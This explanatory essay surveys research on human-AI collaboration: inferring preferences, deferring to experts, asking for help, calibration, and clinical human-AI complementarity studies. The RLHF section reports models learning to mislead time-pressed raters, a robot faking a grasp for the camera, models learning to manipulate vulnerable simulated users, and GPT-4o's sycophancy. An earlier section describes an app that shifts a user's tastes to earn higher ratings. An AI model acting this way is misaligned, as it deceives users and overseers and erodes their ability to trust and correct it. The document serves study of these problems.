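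An AI that teaches people has less need to tell their mistakes from their preferences. In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff compare nudges with "boosts", which improve people's ability to make their own decisions. An AI could show the customer how to read a nutrition label or commit herself in advance. If she simply likes doughnuts, she can ignore the lesson and lose only the time it took. But a boost works only if she is willing to learn and remembers to use it, whereas a nudge also works on people who are tired or in a hurry. Someone still has to decide what is worth teaching, too.

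The economist Robert Sugden raises a more basic objection in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Nudging and preference-inferring software both rely on the assumption that a person has a consistent set of preferences beneath her biases, which can be recovered. Sugden sees no reason to expect this. A customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front need not have made any error of reasoning, and there may be no fact about which she "really" prefers. He would rather give people more opportunities to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be.

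If Sugden is right, some of the methods above estimate something that doesn't exist, and more data will only make their estimates look more certain. His objection has less force against correcting false beliefs. A customer who asks for a salad as soon as she hears about it had made a mistake by any of these standards, and telling her what is on the menu requires no theory of her inner self. Temptation is somewhere in between, because what she wants at the counter conflicts with what she wants on Sunday, and neither is obviously her real preference.

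### When the AI can change what people want

So far we have judged the AI's help by the customer's preferences and treated those preferences as fixed. But the AI can change them. Suppose an app chooses her lunch for 30 days, and its designer rewards it according to her ratings. At first she gives salads 6 points and doughnuts 4, so a month of salads earns the app 180 points. If it serves doughnuts every day instead, she gets used to them and rates them 9 from the sixth day on. The app then earns 5 × 4 + 25 × 9 = 245 points, and she is satisfied. By her original ratings, the month of doughnuts is worth only 120 points.

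Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such situations by letting the AI's actions change the person's reward function. The same event can then be good by her old reward function and bad by her new one. They show that existing methods of training an AI to do what people want can reward it for influencing them in questionable ways.

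No simple rule fixes this. If the app always went by her original ratings, it would ignore changes she made for herself, such as giving up meat. If it went by her latest ratings, it would be rewarded for making her easier to please. If it had to avoid influencing her at all, it could hardly recommend anything, since trying a new dish may change what she likes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight plausible definitions of what the AI should aim for and found that each either can allow undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be practical.

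Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one kind of manipulation occurs when an AI pushes a person into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own wants. Driving a tempted passenger past the doughnut shop to make her easier to satisfy would count. But applying this definition requires knowing what she wants, which behaviour alone can't reveal. The definition also doesn't cover the lunch app, which changes her wants instead of exploiting a weakness in how she pursues them.

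Her prior consent is a better guide there. Someone who asks an app to help her learn to like vegetables has chosen that change based on preferences she already had. The other app got her used to doughnuts without her consent, and her high ratings at the end of the month can't make up for that, because they result from the app's influence.

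## How an AI learns its own limits from people

The AI can also have the wrong model. Çelikok and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles in Food Shelter, the simulation in which a person and an AI collect food on a grid. This time the person judges the risks correctly, and the AI has the person's earlier exaggerated view of them, including the belief that diagonal moves always fail.

An AI that ignored the person scored very badly, because she kept overriding its proposals and it lost 0.2 points each time. An AI that learned from her overrides soon scored about as well as she would have alone. An AI that knew from the start how she would respond did equally well, even though it was just as wrong about the moves.

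### What the AI learns from overrides

The AI can therefore reach the better policy without ever correcting its model. Its model of the moves is fixed, and it is uncertain only about how the person sees the task and how much effort overriding takes. Suppose food lies one diagonal step away. The AI would rather make two straight moves, but it predicts that she will insist on the diagonal. Since the diagonal move will happen whatever it proposes, it proposes the diagonal itself and saves the 0.2 points. Its model treats the diagonal move as sure to fail, so it still expects the next one to fail after seeing nine in ten succeed.

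The improvement lasts only as long as this person stays. With someone who finds overriding too much trouble, the same AI would go back to avoiding diagonal moves. The improvement also depends on the penalty. Without it, the AI would have no reason to change its proposals, because the person's action happens either way. As in the original run, the scores include these penalties, so they don't show how much more food the pair collected once the AI had adapted.

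### Letting the AI doubt its own model

To correct itself, the AI would have to treat its own model as uncertain too. A Bayes-adaptive model can do this by counting how often each outcome follows each action. Suppose the AI starts as if it had seen 20 diagonal moves, one of them successful, so it puts the chance of success at 5 per cent. After 100 real moves with 90 successes, its estimate is 91/120, or about 76 per cent. Overrides would speed this up because they give the AI data on moves it would have avoided.

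The AI could also treat an override as evidence before seeing how the move turns out. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that diagonal moves are unreliable. It expects a person to insist on one 20 per cent of the time if they are unreliable and 90 per cent of the time if they work. After one override, the probability that they are unreliable falls to

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

This calculation includes an estimate of how well the person understands the task. The AI in Food Shelter has no such estimate. If people insisted on diagonal moves equally often whether or not the moves worked, the AI couldn't learn from the person's override whether they work. More overrides from the same person add little information, since they all come from the same belief.

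### Blind spots from a missing feature

Counting outcomes works only if the AI can tell apart situations that need different actions. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that can't. Its example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car can't distinguish an ambulance from other traffic, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over. More experience won't teach it one action that is right in both cases.

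The researchers therefore left the agent's policy alone and trained a second model to predict where that policy might fail, so that the agent could ask for help there. Different real situations can look the same to the agent, and the researchers call what it sees a blind spot if its action is unacceptable in at least one of them. One report of an unacceptable action is thus enough to establish a blind spot, but many reports of acceptable actions can't rule one out. If one in 200 large white vehicles is an ambulance, a car has a 61 per cent chance of passing 100 of them without meeting an ambulance.

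The agent can learn about its blind spots from demonstrations or corrections. In a demonstration, a more knowledgeable supervisor does the task and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. In a correction, the agent does the task and the supervisor stops it when it goes wrong. Demonstrations produce false alarms because the agent's action can differ from the supervisor's and still be acceptable. A statistical method estimates how noisy this feedback is and which situations are probably blind spots. A classifier then extends these labels to situations the agent has not met. This step assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

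In one test, an agent flew a bird between pipes. It had learned to fly high, which was dangerous near some copper pipes, and it couldn't see what the pipes were made of. Its supervisor was a program that knew the best actions. The strict version accepted only the best action, while the lenient version also accepted slightly worse ones.

| When the agent asks for help | Reward, strict supervisor | Share of steps on which it asks | Reward, lenient supervisor | Share of steps on which it asks |
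|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| At blind spots learned from corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| The same, after the supervisor has checked each difference | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best with both supervisors, because corrections show the agent the situations its own policy leads to. A skilled pilot stays low near copper pipes from the start, so a demonstration never shows what goes wrong when the agent flies too high. The worst result also came from feedback that didn't show the agent where its policy led. The lenient supervisor confirmed that the agent's actions early in the flight were acceptable, so the agent stopped asking at that stage, flew high and did worse than if it had never asked.

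Even the best of these agents did far worse than one that always asked. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained the classifier to avoid unnecessary questions as much as missed dangers. They point out that a designer could lower the threshold for asking where errors would do serious harm.

### When to hand a case to a person

Asking for help makes sense only if the person is likely to do better. Research on "learning to defer" compares the two directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, consider an AI that either decides a case itself or hands it over, in which case the person's answer is final. The quantity to minimise is the joint error:

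P(the AI decides and is wrong) + P(the AI defers and the person is wrong)

The best rule follows in three steps:

1. If the AI decides, it should pick the most probable class. If that class has probability p, the AI is wrong with probability 1 − p.
2. If it defers, the probability of an error is 1 − q, where q is the person's chance of being right on cases that look like this one to the AI.
3. Each case adds to the joint error separately, so the total is smallest when every case goes to whoever is less likely to be wrong. The AI should defer when q is greater than p. (When they are equal, the choice makes no difference.)

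Suppose an AI gives a chest X-ray a 70 per cent probability of showing pneumonia, and the radiologist is right on 85 per cent of similar images. The AI should defer to her, because that cuts the chance of an error from 30 to 15 per cent. If it is 60 per cent sure about another image and she is right on 55 per cent of images like that, the AI should decide, so low confidence alone is not enough reason to defer.

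The radiologist may do better because she has the patient's history, which the AI doesn't have. The AI doesn't need the history itself, only how often she is right about such cases. If the designer also counts her time on a case as 0.2 of an error, the AI should defer only when q − 0.2 is greater than p. It would then keep the first X-ray, since 0.65 is less than 0.70.

### Training the AI for the cases people get wrong

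The rule takes the AI's abilities as given, but a designer can also choose what the AI becomes good at. Suppose 60 of every 100 cases are a common type and 40 are a rare type, and the AI is too simple to learn both. It gets 90 per cent of cases right on whichever type it learns and 50 per cent on the other. The person gets 95 per cent of the common cases right and 50 per cent of the rare ones.

| What the AI learns | AI alone | AI that defers by the best rule |
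|---|---|---|
| The common type | 74% | 77% |
| The rare type | 66% | 93% |

The AI that scores worse alone makes the better partner. Teaching the AI the common type would give it the best score alone, but it would add nothing to the person, who already scores 77 per cent without it.

Mozannar and Sontag trained for the joint result by giving a neural network one extra output, which means "defer". The network learns from cases that carry both the correct label and the person's answer. For each case, it minimises

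−log(share given to the correct class) − [person was right] × log(share given to "defer")

where the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The shares of all the outputs add up to 1, so the network has to divide them between answering and deferring. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best division is p/(1 + q) for each class of probability p, and q/(1 + q) for "defer". For the first X-ray, this gives 0.38 to pneumonia, 0.16 to no pneumonia and 0.46 to "defer". The largest share matches the best rule.

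The method was tested on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated person who drew each answer from the labels that about 50 online workers had given the same image. The simulated person alone was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and the joint system 96.3 per cent. The AI decided about half of the images and got 99.2 per cent of those right. A more obvious method trains the AI by itself, estimates how confident the AI and the person each are, and uses the answer of the more confident one. It scored 95.1 per cent, slightly less than the simulated person alone.

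A human-AI team can score better overall and still treat some groups less fairly. In an experiment on detecting offensive tweets, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The simulated expert's gap was 3 points. When the confidence method combined the two, the gap grew to 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's method did not reduce the gap significantly, though they argue that a designer could more easily add fairness requirements to their method.

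Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, also trained the AI together with its rule for when to consult people, and penalised it for each consultation. One of their tasks was finding breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. Pathologists working under time pressure had labelled the images, and another pathologist with unlimited time had supplied the correct answers. Over 68 per cent of the errors made under time pressure fell in a recognisable group containing only 10 per cent of the images. An AI trained separately from the rule was wrong on 29 per cent of that group, while the jointly trained AI made no errors on it. The jointly trained AI made more errors on images that the pathologists almost always got right, but it could leave many of those to them.

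This is a clear example of an AI learning to cover a human weakness, but the sample and the gain were both small. There were 127 images, so the difficult group contained about 13, and the combined loss from errors and questions fell by only 2 per cent. The other task, sorting galaxies into five classes, had 4,000 test images, and joint training cut the loss by an average of 39 per cent for the simplest version of one method and 9 per cent for versions with an extra layer. Wilder and colleagues explain that a simple model can't learn everything, so it matters more which cases it learns. They also found larger gains when missing a cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

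Both groups trained and tested their systems on recorded or simulated answers, so nobody worked through a queue made up only of cases an AI found difficult. People might take more care with such a queue, or tire of it and lose practice with ordinary cases. Either would change q and could make the learned rule wrong. Research on deferral continues to loosen these assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) deals with advice that depends on the expert.

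### Asking before an irreversible mistake

The deferral rule minimises average error, which is a poor goal when a single error can be fatal. If each decision is 99.9 per cent safe, the chance of making 1,000 of them without a fatal error is 37 per cent. An AI also can't learn from its own fatal errors.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked when an AI can avoid such mistakes by consulting a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI doctor. The mentor shows the AI what they would do in the current situation, but the AI never sees how risky its actions were. The AI's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus its own. The researchers wanted this regret to approach zero while the AI asked for help in a shrinking share of situations.

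They first proved that an AI that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe. When the possible situations fall into many small regions, each with its own right action, the mentor's answer in one region doesn't help the AI choose in another. An AI that rarely asks gets answers in only a few regions and has to guess in the rest. Over enough decisions, the small risks from wrong guesses make a catastrophe almost certain, even if the mentor would never cause one.

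The researchers then gave an algorithm that succeeds under further assumptions. It keeps a list of policies the mentor might be following and gives more weight to those that have predicted the mentor's answers well, which keeps mistakes rare. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve these weights. It also asks when it is about to take an action the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation, which keeps each mistake small.

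The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, and the AI knows a family of policies that includes it.
- The family is simple enough to learn, by a standard technical measure. For some families, the situations must also not be concentrated too heavily in particular places.
- What was safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

The guarantee is only that the AI will become nearly as safe as its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI at all.

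The share of situations in which the AI asks may also fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on that share shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n + 2)) over T decisions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit after a million decisions is 10 per cent of its initial level when n is 1, but 72 per cent when n is 10. Describing a real situation usually takes far more than ten numbers. These are worst-case limits, so an AI might need to ask much less in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

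An AI can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, but it also has to be useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to AIs that also have to earn reward. They illustrate the difficulty with two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Trial and error can't help the AI choose, because it gets only one try. They proved that with a mentor, the AI's average shortfall in reward and its rate of asking can both approach zero, even if some errors are permanent and it never sees the same situation twice. The shortfall is measured against a mentor who started from the same place, so an AI that has gone through the wrong door gets no credit for making the best of it.

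These guarantees do not cover the car that can't detect ambulances. It can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from roads where its mentor drove on, so nothing prompts it to ask for help. The third assumption fails because two situations that look identical to the car need different actions. Someone else has to notice the missing feature, as the supervisor did when correcting the bird.

### Learning from people's ratings

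Most human correction of large language models takes another form, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. This lets people teach things they can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a helpful tone.

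The reward model learns what raters choose, including their mistakes. Suppose one answer is correct but plain and another is polished but contains an error. In the few minutes available, 40 per cent of raters notice the error and choose the plain answer, and the rest choose the polished one. The reward model should then score the polished answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Adding raters would make the 60 per cent estimate more precise but would not correct the mistake. The formula treats disagreement with the scores as random, so it turns a mistake that most raters share into a preference.

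*Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes an early example. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured the same problem in language models. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct program for a set task. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but did not do the tasks any better. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had trained the models to deceive. The time limit probably made people judge less accurately than a careful expert would, but professional raters also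 work under time limits.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes later experiments with simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, models trained on user feedback learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. A check on average users could easily miss this.

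A version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test and trial results.

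Developers can avoid the raters' limits where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. But a program can miss errors it doesn't test for, and no program can determine whether advice to a grieving person was good. For that kind of advice, the AI still depends on people's judgment, including any errors people share.

### Whether language models know when they are wrong

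To hand over the right cases, a language model needs a fair estimate of its own chance of being right. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the probabilities large models gave their answers roughly matched how often they were right on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The developer's later training can weaken this match. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before that training and clearly less closely after it.

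Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination partly to how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that admits ignorance. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is higher than the zero for "I don't know" only if p is above 0.75. If t were the person's chance of being right, the model would score best by answering only when it was more likely than the person to be right, which is also the best rule for deferral.

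OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its models from that year on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By the usual standard, o4-mini is slightly better. But if each model passed the questions it declines to a person who can answer half of them, the pair with gpt-5-thinking-mini would be right on 48 per cent of all the questions, and the pair with o4-mini on about 24.5 per cent.

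Training can reward a model for honest confidence as well as for right answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model state its confidence q with each answer and rewarded it with

c − (c − q)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.99 earns only 0.21. The average reward for an honest model is p², which rises with p, so it still pays to be right. The method made the models' confidence much more accurate without making their answers worse, including on kinds of question they had not trained on. Ordinary training for right answers alone made their confidence less accurate.

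Results are less encouraging when a model has to predict in advance whether it will succeed at a whole task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), all the models tested were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. In tasks with many steps, several became more overconfident as they went along. An overconfident assistant would tend to ask for help too late.

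The best rule for when an AI should defer depends on both how likely the AI is to be right and how likely the person is to be right. Perfectly accurate confidence provides only the first, and a general-purpose assistant often has no record of how well its user handles such cases. If the assistant is 60 per cent sure about a drug interaction, it should defer to a pharmacist who is right 95 per cent of the time. A parent who is right 30 per cent of the time would do better with the assistant's answer and a warning about how uncertain it is.

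## When a person and an AI together beat either alone

When an AI defers a case to a person, the person decides it alone. In most experiments, though, the person sees the AI's answer before making the final decision. Whether this leads to complementarity depends on what the person does when the AI disagrees. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out the exact conditions for yes-or-no questions and applies them to seven clinical studies.

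### Eight patterns of right and wrong

In each of these studies, doctors gave a first answer without help, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the studies. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in video clips of the bowel with help from a real AI.

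| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

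With only two possible answers, a doctor and an AI who are both wrong have given the same answer. In the 245 endoscopy cases in the second row, a doctor therefore changed to the correct answer even though the AI had agreed with her original one.

Human correction means that when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not. The knee study did not show this, since radiologists who overruled the AI were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. AI correction means that when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not. The study did show this, with the AI right 46 times and wrong 21 times.

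Suppose the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree. Campagner and colleagues proved that complementarity then holds exactly when both corrections hold. The argument is short:

1. The final decision differs from the AI's answer only when it sides with the person.
2. In each of those cases, one of the two is right and the other is wrong. The team gains a right answer over the AI if the person is right, and loses one if the AI is right.
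3. The team therefore beats the AI alone exactly when the person is right in more than half of those cases, which is human correction.
4. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the team beats the person alone exactly when AI correction holds.

If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person's corrections of the AI are enough for the team to beat both, since a team that beats the AI also beats the person. If the person is more accurate, the AI's corrections of the person are enough.

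Real doctors sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares, so Campagner and colleagues also give a condition that covers every case. Write 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order doctor, AI, final decision. Complementarity holds exactly when

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > Pr(110) − Pr(001)

and

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > Pr(110) − Pr(001)

The left-hand sides measure how strong human correction and AI correction are. The right-hand side is the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

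In the knee study, the left-hand side of the first condition is 202 − 238 = −36 cases and the right-hand side is 11 − 1 = 10. The condition fails by 46 cases, which is how far the team fell short of the AI. Of 1,548 decisions, the team got 1,196 right (0.77) and the AI got 1,242 right (0.80). The radiologists alone got 1,181 right (0.76), so the AI helped them a little, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

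In the endoscopy study, doctors working with the AI scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the doctors alone and 0.73 for the AI alone. When the doctors kept their own answer against the AI's, they corrected an AI error 954 times and overrode a right answer 251 times. Switching to the AI's answer fixed 827 of their own errors but lost 540 answers they had right. They also gained 72 right answers by changing an answer that they and the AI had agreed on.

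These theorems hold for any set of counts, so no experiment could contradict them. They show where a team gains or loses correct answers, but not how to get a doctor to overrule the AI at the right moments.

### Why four of the seven teams fell short

Three of the seven studies showed complementarity. AI correction held in all seven, and human correction failed in the other four.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | Sided with doctor: right / wrong | Sided with AI: right / wrong |
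|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
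| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

The AI was more accurate than the doctors in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that people come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it.

The doctors in the four failed teams overruled the AI often, but they were not selective enough about when to do it. The radiologists in the knee study disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases, or 87 per cent. In the other three failures, doctors kept their own answer in 68 to 74 per cent of disagreements. In the endoscopy study, where the team succeeded, they did so in 47 per cent.

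The stronger the AI, the more selective people must be about overriding it. In the knee study's disagreements, the AI was right 284 times and the radiologists 223 times, a ratio of 1.27. To do better than the AI alone, the radiologists had to be more than 1.27 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. They kept 91 per cent of their right answers and 84 per cent of their wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.08. The doctors reading heart traces were more selective, with a ratio of 1.45, but they needed a ratio above 2.08 because their AI was right about twice as often as they were when they disagreed.

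A person can respond sensibly to an AI's answers and still do worse with it than the AI would alone. Researchers often aim for "appropriate reliance", which means that people accept more of the AI's right answers than they reject, and reject more of its wrong answers than they accept. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 130 cases, and the AI is right in 100 of them and the person in the other 30. If she accepts 60 of the AI's right answers and rejects 20 of its wrong ones, she meets both conditions. The team then gets 80 of the 130 cases right, while the AI alone would get 100.

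Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that the seven studies are not a controlled test. The tasks, doctors and AI systems all differed, so the counts can't show that the AI's strength caused the failures. The AI was simulated in five of the studies. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, comes from only 12 images. Seven doctors reading each image once would make 84 decisions, but the published counts add up to 288. The doctors committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

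### Why no fixed rule is safe

If doctors are not selective enough, a fixed rule for settling disagreements may not help. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) showed in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whoever is more confident can make the team do worse than either member alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. A person or an AI is perfectly calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the answer is yes. For example, the answer is yes in exactly 90 per cent of the cases where they put the probability of a yes at 0.9.

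The following 100 cases show how this can happen.

| Number of cases | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.9 | 0.9 | always yes |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | always no |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | always no |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes in 8, no in 4 |

The person gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in 80 cases, and the answer is yes in 72 of them. She gives it 0.4 in the other 20, and the answer is yes in 8. She is therefore calibrated, and so is the AI. Each gets 84 cases right alone. But the more confident of the two is wrong in all 16 cases where they disagree, so a team that follows whoever is more confident gets only 76 right. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.65 in each disagreement, which leads to the same 16 mistakes.

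A team needs to know how often the person is right when the AI disagrees with her. Calibration describes only how often she is right overall.

Peng and colleagues proved that the problem affects every fixed rule that uses only the two probabilities. If such a rule never does worse than the less accurate party on any task, it must in effect always follow the same party, except when the other is certain. A calibrated party who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so it is safe to follow them, but a probability of 0.95 doesn't give this guarantee. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest putting one party in charge and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

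Campagner and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as making complementarity generally impossible for such rules. A fixed rule can work very well on a particular task, but it can't be trusted on a task where nobody has checked it. Records of both parties' answers and the correct ones would show that in these 100 cases the less confident party is right in every disagreement, and that following that party would give 92 right answers. Mozannar and Sontag's deferral method learns from such records.

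Even with good records, complementarity may be impossible. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved this using a model that divides a task into types of case and assumes that the team's error rate on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. If one party is at least as good as the other on every type, the team can't beat that party. The team also can't beat both parties if each party's own error rate is the same across all types.

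Suppose there are two equally common types of case. If the AI errs on 10 per cent of the first type and 25 per cent of the second, while the person errs on 20 and 30 per cent, the team can do no better than follow the AI. If the AI instead errs on 10 and 40 per cent, it and the person each err on 25 per cent of all cases, but a team that follows the AI on the first type and the person on the second errs on only 20 per cent. This example assumes that the person can't tell, within a single type, which of the AI's answers look wrong.

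The possible gain also depends on the kind of answer. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares teams with the oracle ceiling, the score from always choosing the better of the person's and the AI's answers. A team can beat this ceiling by combining two estimates of a quantity. If the person estimates 10, the AI 20 and the true value is 15, their average is exactly right. Compromise doesn't help in this way with yes-or-no questions. If the person gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the AI gives it 0.8, any value in between is worse than 0.8.

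Ferrario suggests the oracle ceiling may be the appropriate standard when stakes are high. It seems too strict for deciding whether to use a team at all. A team that gets 94 cases right when each member alone gets 80 would fail it if the ceiling were 95.

### Good enough to help before good enough to replace

AI systems also improve, which changes what a person can add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI who both estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues. The person has already seen some of the AI's clues but treats its estimate as independent evidence, so she counts the shared clues twice. In experiments, people often make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect.

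Suppose a doctor has 50 clues, and her background knowledge is worth another 50. She already knows 60 per cent of the AI's clues. The table shows the expected squared error of each estimate, so lower is better.

| AI's clues | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, counting shared clues twice | Doctor with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
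| 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 75 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The doctor does slightly worse with the weak AI, because it adds only four new clues and causes her to double-count six she already had. She and the AI with 50 clues do better together than either does alone. The AI with 75 clues does better alone than with her.

The figures for the doctor who counts shared clues twice come from the formula

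error = 1/T + 2λa/T²

Here *a* is the information in the AI's clues, *T* is the total information from the doctor's clues, the AI's clues and background knowledge, and *λ* is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. (In the example, 50 clues count as 1.) The first part is the error she would make if all the clues were separate, and the second is the penalty for the overlap.

In this example, the AI starts to help the doctor once it has more than 20 clues and does better without her once it has more than about 60, so complementarity is possible in between. If she knew 80 per cent of its clues, the AI would need more than 60 to help her but only more than 50 to outperform her, so the two would never do best together. Complementarity therefore requires the AI to become good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. With the doctor's figures, this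 happens only if she knows less than 75 per cent of the AI's clues. If she knows less than half of them, even a weak AI helps.

A doctor who allowed for the overlap would benefit from the AI at every stage, but with the strongest AI in the table, the team would barely outperform the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person, unless people also get better at using it. They recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

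When a person and an AI have separate evidence, their agreement can be very informative. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 per cent. If both flag it, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83 per cent, which could justify treatment even if one flag alone would not.

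These results are theoretical. In the model, the doctor knows exactly how accurate the AI is and misjudges only the overlap. The overlap also stays stable as the AI improves, which may not hold if the AI gets new kinds of data, for example from a new sensor. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real professions to future work.

### What happens in experiments on average

In experiments, AI usually helps people, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples.

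| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when the task is to choose between options | −0.27 |
| The same, when the task is to create something | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person is better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI is better alone | −0.54 |

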